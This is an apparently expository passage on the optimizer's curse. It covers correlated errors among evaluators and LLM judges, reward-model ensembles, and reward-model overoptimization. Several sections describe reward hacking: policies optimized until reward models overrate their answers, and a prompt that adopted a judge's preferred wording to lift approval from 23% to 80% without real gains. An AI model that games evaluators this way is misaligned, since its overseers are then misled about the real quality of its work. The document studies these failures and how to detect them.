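Whether plans share an offset also depends on what the agent compares. If the agent must choose which of sixteen web services to work on and has one plan for each, every plan has its own offset. The 16 points of variance then affect the ranking just as repeatable error does. If the plans' true values vary as before, the overestimation of the chosen plan rises from 17.5 points to 18.9.

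### How correlation changes the optimizer's curse

In a passage from their original paper that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation between the options' estimates to reduce the disappointment and negative correlation to increase it. In the two-option example described earlier, if the two errors always have opposite signs, one estimate is always too high and the agent always picks it. The disappointment is then the full size of the error, compared with half of it if the errors are independent.

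For normally distributed errors, we can derive the size of the effect. Suppose N options are equally good, and their errors have standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ, zero or more, between every pair. Each error can then be written as

error of option i = σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) · Z_i

where Z₀ is a standard normal draw that all the options share and Z_i is a separate draw for option i. The shared term raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it can't affect which option wins, and it averages zero. The winner is the option with the largest Z_i, which averages m_N. The expected overestimation is therefore

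σ · m_N · √(1 − ρ)

When the options have equal value, a correlation of 0.14 between their errors lowers the overestimation by only 7%, and a correlation of 0.75 is needed to halve it. The reduction is larger if the options differ in value, because with less error, more of the winner's lead is real. As the differences in value become very large, the overestimation approaches 1 − ρ times what it would be with uncorrelated errors, where ρ is the correlation.

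This formula is for comparing evaluators with the same total error. Adding a shared error to an existing evaluator raises both σ and ρ, and the two changes cancel. If the running example's plans were equally good, choosing among sixteen would add 17.7 points to the overestimation with or without the varying offset. Smith and Winkler's statement is therefore correct if a shared error replaces errors about single options, but adding a shared error to the existing errors does not reduce the overestimation.

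### Errors shared by some of the options

Smith and Winkler's second practical example is a set of strategies for one research project that all use the same estimated probability of technical success. An error in that probability has a larger effect on strategies with larger payoffs, so it is not quite a common offset. Suppose one strategy costs 45 and pays 100 if the technology works, while another costs 17 and pays 50. If the true probability is 50%, they are worth 5 and 8. An analyst who estimates the probability at 60% will value them at 15 and 13 and choose the wrong one.

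Errors can also affect only some options, such as all the plans that use one tool. Suppose eight of an agent's sixteen plans use a caching library that the agent overrates by 10 points, but the plans otherwise vary as in the running example. The agent will choose a caching plan about 80% of the time instead of 50%, but the error won't change how the caching plans rank against each other.

A single correlation for the whole pool would hide this pattern. Investigators who suspect a particular tool can draw two plans from each decision, one that uses the tool and one that doesn't, and subtract the second plan's error from the first's. The offset cancels because both plans come from the same decision. With 100 decisions, the average difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 10-point error is easy to detect. Investigators must either suspect the tool in advance or record enough features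 of each plan to search for it, and a search through many features is likely to pick out differences that are due to chance.

### Errors shared by several evaluators

Suppose J evaluators score the same option, each with errors of variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two of them. The error of their average score has variance

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but not the first. A panel of J evaluators is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) evaluators with independent errors, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. Correlation between evaluators' errors therefore limits how much averaging can help, even though correlation between options' errors reduces overestimation.

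Suppose the agent in the running example recruits other evaluators whose errors are the same size, and half the variance of the repeatable error (18 of the 36) is common to all of them. The correlation between two evaluators' errors about one plan is then 18/100, or 0.18. The agent averages the evaluators' scores before choosing among sixteen plans.

| Evaluators averaged | Overestimation, no shared errors about plans | Overestimation, half of the repeatable variance shared |
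|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Both columns assume that every evaluator has an average offset of 5 points, so averaging never removes it. The last 2.9 points in the right-hand column come from choosing plans that all the evaluators overrate.

Arbuzov works through a similar case, a leaderboard that ranks 20 equally good language models by the average score of a panel of judges. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. Each judge has lasting preferences for particular models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and occasion noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score is too high by m_20, or 1.87, times the standard deviation of the averaged error.

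| Panel | Correlation of preferences | Overestimation of the winner | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | any | 2.09 | |
| 10 judges | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10 judges | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 10 judges | 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.89 |

An overestimate of 1.07 log-odds makes a model that succeeds half the time appear to succeed 74% of the time. Most of the improvement from 2.09 to 1.07 comes from averaging out noise. If the correlation is 0.9, adding 90 judges to the panel of ten would lower the overestimate only to 0.91, because it can't fall below 0.89.

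This limit depends on the variance of the judges' preferences multiplied by their correlation, so choosing judges with less similar preferences lowers it only if those preferences aren't much stronger. Judges with a correlation of 0.3 but preferences twice as strong would have a limit of 1.02, which is worse than 0.89. Arbuzov has not estimated these quantities from a real panel, so the example only shows how the errors combine.

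### What disagreement between evaluators can reveal

It's tempting to judge a panel by how well its members agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what this agreement can show. They write each judge's error about an answer, after removing the judge's offset for that prompt, as c + u_j. Here c is the part that all the judges share and u_j is judge j's own part. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

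variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean. It doesn't depend on c, because a shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount.

Suppose two panels each have four judges, and every judge has an error variance of 40. In the first panel, 36 of this variance is shared, so the expected disagreement is 3 and the average score has an error variance of 37. In the second panel, none is shared, so the expected disagreement is 30 and the average score has an error variance of 10. Choosing the panel with less disagreement would mean choosing the one whose average has almost four times the error variance.

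More elaborate statistics on the same scores can't solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that for any pattern of shared error, some other set of true values would produce exactly the same scores without that error. If three judges score plan B at 71, 73 and 75, it may be worth about 73, or it may be worth 52 and all three may be about 21 points too high. The scores alone can't show which is true. Sunkavalli's analysis of essay judges, described earlier, had the same limit.

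Investigators therefore need either gold labels or an assumption about how shared errors arise. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues that relies on such an assumption. It models the judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden shared influences, and can recover the quality without labels if the assumed structure is right.

Afrin and Shihab also give upper limits on overestimation and lost quality for an agent that picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If v is the variance of the panel's average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimation is at most the panel's offset plus √(2v ln K). The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best available answer, is at most 2√(2v ln K). The offset affects only the limit on overestimation. In the running example with sixteen plans, that limit is 28.5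 points, while the actual overestimation is 17.5.

### Noisy gold labels

An error in a gold label looks the same as an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose the engineers' load test measures plan B at 48 when its true value is 52. Every evaluator's measured error on plan B (its score minus the label) will then be 4 points too high.

If the label's errors average zero, have variance τ², and are independent of the evaluators' errors, they add τ² to the apparent variance of each evaluator's errors and to the apparent covariance between any two evaluators' errors. If the label errors in the running example had a variance of 25, the apparent correlation between two evaluators' errors would rise from 0.18 to (18 + 25)/(100 + 25), or 0.34. The disagreement between the two evaluators would stay the same.

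The effect of label noise on the correlation across options depends on whether plans share label errors. If each plan's label has its own error, the noise adds only to the variance within decisions, so the correlation falls from 0.14 to 0.11. If all the plans in a decision share the same label error, perhaps because the engineers tested them on one unusually quiet day, the error looks like an offset that varies between decisions and raises the correlation to 0.29.

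Two independent labels for each option remove the artefact. Investigators compute one evaluator's errors with the first label and another evaluator's errors with the second, then take the covariance. Because the two labels' errors are independent, they average out, leaving only the errors the evaluators share. The variance of the panel's average error can be estimated the same way, by computing that average once with each label and taking the covariance of the two results.

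Afrin and Shihab simulated 200,000 errors from a panel of four judges whose average error had a true variance of 0.625.

| Variance of each label's error | Estimate with one label | Estimate with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

To remove the offset, investigators draw two options from the same decision and subtract one option's error from the other's, once with each set of labels. They then multiply the two differences and halve the product. The average of this result over many decisions is the variance of the errors that can change the winner, which is 100 for a single evaluator in the running example.

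The same calculation with two evaluators gives the part they share. Investigators multiply the first evaluator's difference, calculated with the first label, by the second evaluator's difference, calculated with the second label, and halve the result. In the example with recruited evaluators, the average would be 18. But with one pair of plans from each of 100 decisions, the standard error would be about 10 even if the labels were perfect, so a useful estimate would need around a thousand decisions or many more labelled plans per decision.

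The two labels must have independent errors, which is hard to guarantee. Two similar language models might misjudge the same answers and also share mistakes with the evaluators they are supposed to check. A mistake that a label shares with an evaluator doesn't show up in the comparison, so the evaluator looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend taking labels from different kinds of sources, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge.

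In their test with real models, Afrin and Shihab used two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, as stand-ins for gold labels. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the sources of the labels disagree this much, the measured loss from choosing depends heavily on which one an investigator uses. Afrin and Shihab conclude that only the simulation has verified the two-label method. They also used the method to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error for the mathematics problems, but the limit was too loose to be useful because uncertainty about the variance outweighed the estimate. They had 80 pairs of answers and calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000.

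Label errors can affect even a standard benchmark. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on the more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. All 37 were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On one of these, they all chose the same answer, which was marked wrong because the test was flawed. Reading the questions with the most agreement on a wrong answer is therefore an easy check to make before measuring shared error.

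### How similar language models' errors are

In the largest of these comparisons, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

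Shared errors can make a model used as a judge overestimate another model. If the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it will accept a wrong answer whenever both models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models related to the judge. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

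Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Noise in the human ratings, which they acknowledge are subjective, could explain some of this correlation. But if the models shared no error, the human noise would need almost twice the variance of the models' own errors to produce a correlation of 0.65. The figure also pools résumés for different jobs. If all the models rated every applicant for one job too highly, the correlation would rise even though the ranking of those applicants stayed the same.

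More reliable labels exist for language inference, where the task is usually to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of 1,000 items. For each item, 100 people had provided labels, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. In the third set, AlphaNLI, the judges instead chose the more plausible of two explanations.

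| Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel's vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been. Kohli measured item difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators and found that some items being harder for every judge explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on MNLI. Two established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap across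 all the tests.

A majority label may be a poor standard where people disagree. If 55 annotators choose one label and 45 another, all the judges that choose the second label count as wrong together. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three collections but compared 32 judges with the full distribution of human answers. Between 34% and 44% of the variation in the judges' errors remained after averaging, compared with the 3% expected if the errors were uncorrelated. This corresponds to average correlations between 0.32 and 0.42, close to Kohli's. With 100 human labels per item, random error in the labels is too small to explain these correlations.

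The 32 judges matched the human distribution about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels would, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would raise this number by only 4% to 6%. They also found that a panel with more varied errors isn't necessarily more accurate. In a constructed example with four judges, their measure of variety rose by 14% while the squared error of the average rose by 25%. A measure of variety can therefore be misleading if it ignores how the errors combine in the average.

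The pattern also appears outside language inference. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, to check product labels for online shops. It reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still did better than any single member. Adding a new prompt for the same model helped much less than adding a model from another family.

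Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. Both kinds may apply the grading instructions too literally, give top marks too rarely or have learned the same assumptions in training. Disagreement among the human raters could also contribute, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

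All these figures describe errors across many questions or documents. An agent choosing among plans needs to know how strongly evaluators' errors correlate on the plans it is comparing, and that correlation may be higher or lower. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows that the difference can be large. As Afrin and Shihab describe its results on 5,000 chatbot prompts, a judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much more useful for picking the best of four answers than it was, because most of the judge's agreement with the labels came from differences between prompts.

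### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers training language models with reward models had already found that averaging has limits. A language model optimised strongly enough for high scores starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and their real quality can fall. An ensemble of reward models seemed likely to prevent this, because all of them would have to overrate the same answer.

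Two groups tested ensembles in 2023. According to Afrin and Shihab, Coste and colleagues compared using the average score with using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement. They found that the last two, more cautious rules could greatly reduce the problem, particularly when the training labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models protected better when they were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the last stage. Even so, all members of the ensemble shared some failures, which the language model learned to exploit.

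Later work, including CARE, looked for ways to combine the models better or with less compute. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models, so only one model has to run.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and reward models picked the best. The overestimation of the chosen answer fell from 1.19 standardised score units with one reward model to 0.80 with four, but the four were worth only about 1.6 independent ones. The labels came from a separate reward model, however. Its noise could have made the errors look more alike than they were, while any mistakes it shared with the four would have made them look less alike.

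A second experiment avoided that difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tried every possible panel of five reward models. The full panel picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and overestimated its choices by less. No other rule tested for combining the scores, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and CARE, picked detectably better answers than the plain average. The experiment could have missed moderate differences, because the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt and many prompts had no correct answer among the candidates.

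Li and colleagues improved a panel more by replacing judges than by adding them. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This raised the panel's effective size, measured by the variety of its errors, by 25% to 56%, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from dropping accurate judges that repeated one another's errors.

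Some systems must act on a panel's verdict without a gold label. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels of judges that check factual claims without sources. It estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim and sends risky approvals to be checked against evidence instead of treating agreement as proof.

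## Does the overestimation change when the distribution of tasks or actions changes?

An evaluator that is accurate on familiar tasks may be much less accurate on new ones. The tasks can change, for example when engineers give a database to an agent that has only worked on web services. The options can also change while the tasks stay the same, for example when a new version of the agent drafts plans in a different style.

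To test for an effect, investigators measure the overestimation of random options and how overestimation grows with N, first on familiar tasks and then on new ones, using the same kind of gold label. They need both measurements because the overestimation at a single N can rise for several reasons. The table shows what would happen in the running example if one quantity changed at a time.

| Change on the new tasks | Random plan (N = 1) | Best of 16 | Best of 16, scored again |
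|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Average offset rises from 5 to 14 | 14.0 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise doubles to 16 | 5.0 | 31.0 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of the repeatable error doubles to 12 | 5.0 | 25.9 | 19.5 |
| Standard deviation of the true values halves to 5 | 5.0 | 20.8 | 10.7 |

Each change increases the overestimation of the best of sixteen plans, so someone who saw only that plan might blame bias every time. A larger offset also raises the average error on random plans, whereas the other changes leave it at 5 points. Scoring the winner again then separates noise from repeatable error. The overestimation falls by 22.8 of its 31.0 points if the noise has doubled, but by only 6.4 of 25.9 if the repeatable error has doubled.

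In the last row, the evaluator hasn't changed, but the new plans are closer in true value, so less of the winner's estimated lead reflects a real difference. Investigators can recognise this case by using the growth curve and the spread of the estimates to work out the variance of the true values.

A real change of tasks may alter several of these quantities at once. With one random plan from each of 100 familiar decisions and 100 new ones, the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of about 1.5 points. This comparison would easily detect a 9-point rise in the offset, but would detect a 3-point rise only about half the time.

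### An unchanged evaluator can seem to get worse

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives an example in which a perfect evaluator's measured accuracy falls almost to that of a coin flip. A language model solved school math problems, and an answer succeeded only if it was correct and in a required boxed format. A separate checker judged the format alone. The researchers measured the checker's accuracy as how often it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure.

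Training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, mainly because almost all its answers now had the right format. About 16% of failures had the right format before training, and about 96% did afterwards. A perfect format checker ranks a success above every badly formatted answer but gives a well-formatted wrong answer the same score as a success. If ties count as half correct, the checker's measured accuracy is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures with the right format. Its accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.52, although it made no mistakes about format before or after training.

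The checker was compared with a label for the whole task, and training had removed most of the failures it was meant to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing such a checker on those failures specifically and keeping a supply of them for testing. Similarly, investigators who compare an evaluator's accuracy before and after a change need to know whether the mix of options has also changed.

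### Testing a judge's calibration on new policies

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) developed a version of the distribution-change test for language models used as judges. The study collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from five policies, each a language model with its instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers.

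GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the gold labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan used answers from the base policy to fit a rising curve that predicts the gold label from the judge's score. Some versions also used the answer's length, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

They then applied the same curve to another policy and computed each labelled answer's residual, the gold label minus the prediction. The average residual is the amount by which the predictions misstate the policy's average quality, so they tested whether it differs from zero. They recommend 50 to 200 gold labels for each new policy.

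Three of the four new policies passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed with an average residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001), so its predictions were 0.31 too high on average. The prompts were the same for every policy, so the failure came from a change in the answers. The optimizer's curse was not the cause, because nobody had selected the answers for their scores.

Part of a gap like this can arise even if the judge's errors stay the same. A curve fitted to noisy scores pulls its predictions towards the average quality of the policy that supplied the data. In the running example, about half of any difference between scores is real, so the curve would halve those differences. If a new agent's plans were truly 20 points worse, their scores would fall by 20 points but the predictions by only about 10. The predictions would then be about 10 points too high, while the raw scores would still be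 5 points too high.

Landesberg and Narayan saw this effect in a separate experiment with 9,999 pairs of answers. They changed how often the first answer won in the calibration data but not in the test data. The bias of the calibrated estimates grew in proportion to the mismatch and was −0.14 in one setting. We can therefore conclude from the −0.31 that the predictions are wrong for the unhelpful policy, but we can't tell how much of the error comes from a change in the judge. Comparing the raw scores with the gold labels would help to determine this, provided that both use the same scale.

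An average residual of zero can mislead, as can an average error of zero in the unselected-options test. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that errors can cancel across subgroups and at the extremes of the score range. They suggest dividing the answers into ten bands by score and checking the average residual in each.

The result also depends on the choice of judge and gold label. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, with unit tests as the gold label, the average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). In the main experiment, OpenAI made both the judge and the model that supplied the labels, and the test cannot detect mistakes that the two models share.

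### Selection changes the distribution too

An agent that picks the highest-rated of many options acts on a very different set of options from the one its evaluator usually sees. Suppose we rank all the options an agent might draft by score, and the agent drafts N of them. It picks one from the top 1% unless all N fall outside it, so the probability of a top 1% pick is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 4% at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64.

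Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this fact to work out when more options help. Let u be an option's score rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of options at that rank. The average true value of the best-rated of N options is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. An evaluator affects this value only through how it ranks the options, so a common offset leaves V(N) unchanged.

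Adding one more option to the comparison changes V by

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N is the probability that all the existing options rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is 0.80 for four options and 0.985 for sixty-four. Therefore, whether another option helps depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near that rank. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot change direction more often than Q does, so comparing more options never hurts if higher scores always mean better options on average.

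A defect at the top of the ranking has little effect until N is large, because small samples rarely include the affected options. If it affects only the top 1% of scores, it can change V by at most 4% of the range of true values at N = 4, but by up to 92% at N = 256.

Overestimation grows with the number of options compared, N, whenever errors differ between options. It is more serious if the winner's true value falls as N grows, because the agent would then do better by comparing fewer options. The history of reward-model experiments shows why it is unsafe to treat such a fall as proof of systematic error.

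### The reward-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of a downturn. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold labels. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimized a language model's outputs for high scores from the smaller models.

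They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-N, they used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give as an upper limit. It is 1.8 for sixteen options and 10 for sixty thousand. If d is the square root of the divergence, the improvement in the gold score closely followed

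R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 options, then checked it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, a similar formula with a logarithm fitted better.

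Larger reward models did better, and so did those with more training data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave little improvement over chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its reward-model score and its gold score was almost the same as for a smaller one. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that answers from the original language model averaged zero. Their curves therefore leave out any initial offset and show only the overestimation that optimisation added.

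Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score fell. If a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed error, as in the running example, a higher score always means a higher true value on average. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or something else was wrong. They expected the main cause to be the reward model's failure on unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their experiments did not test whether this or a different error distribution caused the fall.

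Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an evaluator may already be badly wrong about some ordinary answers, as well as unfamiliar ones, and that optimisation then makes those ordinary answers more common. In a production system that Wahi describes, one change to a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

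### Later scaling results

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and studied the amount of training data more closely. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to produce the gold labels and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt.

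Their theory treats alignment as choosing among independent, normally distributed options using a limited number of comparisons. If K is the permitted divergence from the original language model, M the number of comparisons and σ the standard deviation of the true values, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

σ · √(min(ln M, K))

Once K exceeds ln M, further search cannot raise this limit unless the reward model gets more data. Even with more data the limit rises slowly, because √(ln M) increases by only 40% when M grows from 600 to 300,000.

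For the smallest reward model, the peak gains fitted the square root of log M very well (R² = 0.992), much better than √M (0.803) or M (0.571). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and the difference was not statistically significant for that model. When noise reversed about a third of the preference labels, the fit was slightly looser but the pattern was the same. The theory limits only the height of the peak, so it does not settle what causes a downturn afterward.

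The pattern also appears with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a written list of grading criteria, then tested it on a different set of health questions. After about 240 training steps, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar test with science questions, the gold score ended 22 points below its peak.

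In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, the test questions differed from the training questions, and the model's answers changed during training. The test questions were the same at every step, so the gap widened because the answers changed. The unfamiliar questions may partly explain the size of the initial gap.

### Noise with heavy tails

Gui and colleagues worked out what happens if the errors are independent of true value but not normally distributed, the other explanation that Gao and colleagues had left open. The result depends on how likely very large errors are. An option with an extremely high score either is very good or has a very large error, and the second explanation becomes more plausible as very large errors become more likely.

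Suppose half the options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The table gives the probability that an option is good when its score is 2, 5 or 20. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal distribution and produces large errors more often, and the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom produces them far more often still.

| Distribution of the errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
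|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good options and 2 for bad | 67% | 2% | almost 0% |

With normal errors, an error of 20 is so much less likely than an error of 19 that a score of 20 almost certainly belongs to a good option. With Laplace errors, the ratio between the two probabilities is the same at every high score, so a higher score is no further evidence that the option is good. With Student-t errors, an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19, so the chance that an option scoring 20 is good falls back towards 50%.

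As the number of options N grows, the winner's score becomes more extreme, and the effect on its average true value depends on the error distribution. With normal errors, the average true value approaches the best possible value, with Laplace errors it levels off below that, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average of a random option. In the heavy-tailed case, if comparing a moderate number of options does better than random choice, the average true value must peak and then fall, even though every option's error is independent of its value and averages zero.

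In the last row of the table, all errors are normally distributed, but they vary more for bad options, so most of the extreme scores belong to bad options. Gui and colleagues prove that the true value of the highest-scoring option approaches that of the options with the largest error variance, which can be worse than a random choice. A language model's evaluator might behave like this if it scored sound answers consistently but confused ones erratically.

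Simulations tested these predictions with choices among up to 512 options. True values had a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with the scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. With a very heavy-tailed error distribution (2.5 degrees of freedom) and a correlation of 0.5, the true value of the chosen option peaked at 12 options and had fallen by 0.50 at 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 options and fell by 0.30. A more accurate evaluator delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it.

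Errors that varied more for worse options caused even larger losses. In one case, the true value fell by 1.94 from its peak and ended below the average value of a randomly chosen option. In another, the true value still began to fall even though the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

These results depend on how the errors are distributed, not on whether they recur. Heavy-tailed occasion noise would produce the same downturn, even though scoring the winner again would, on average, remove the inflation from its score. A downturn therefore proves that high scores have stopped indicating high value, but not that the error is systematic.

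### Downturns in real pools of answers

Gui and colleagues also examined real answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems from MATH-500, and four reward models scored each answer both with and without the question. The answers were the same in both conditions, so any difference came from the scores.

Removing the question greatly changed the results for the reward model Tulu-3 8B. With the question, the share of correct choices was highest at N = 64. Without it, the share was highest at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 5.4 points more often than the average answer with the question, but 3.1 points less often without it.

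The unfamiliar format may have contributed as much to the reward model's failure as the missing question did. Removing the question had also put the answer where the user's message would normally be. Gui and colleagues therefore restored the usual format and replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted. The best N was then 96, and the later fall of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the best N was 16, and the fall of 1.0 point was again not significant.

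The other fifteen combinations of reward model, format and problem set showed no statistically supported downturn. For a wider test, Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. Thirteen reward models had scored these answers on five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

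With Eurus-RM-7B, one of these six, choosing between two programs helped slightly, but by N = 32 the share of correct choices had fallen 5.9 points from its peak. Three other reward models chose worse than random selection even with only two programs to compare, and their losses at N = 32 were 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points. The highest-scoring incorrect programs were longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the required function and include documentation. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

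The same reward model could be reliable on one language model's programs and unreliable on another's. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the eighth that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often. The programming problems were the same, so this is another example of errors that change with the options instead of the tasks. Selecting programs with the other five failing reward models also helped for some language models and hurt for others. Testing a reward model on one language model's programs could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it on another's.

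### Choosing a limit on the number of options

If the true value peaks at a moderate N, an agent can avoid the downturn by comparing fewer options. Gui and colleagues tested a rule for setting this limit. They split the prompts in half and used one half to check whether the top-scoring eighth was worse than average. If it was, they chose the N between 1 and 32 that gave the most correct answers on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, because the best limit for the first half would partly reflect luck.

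For the six failing combinations, the limits raised the share of correct choices by an average of 9.2 points. Across all 65 combinations, they raised it by an average of only 0.85 points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68), since most combinations needed no limit. A softer rule, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, did about as well.

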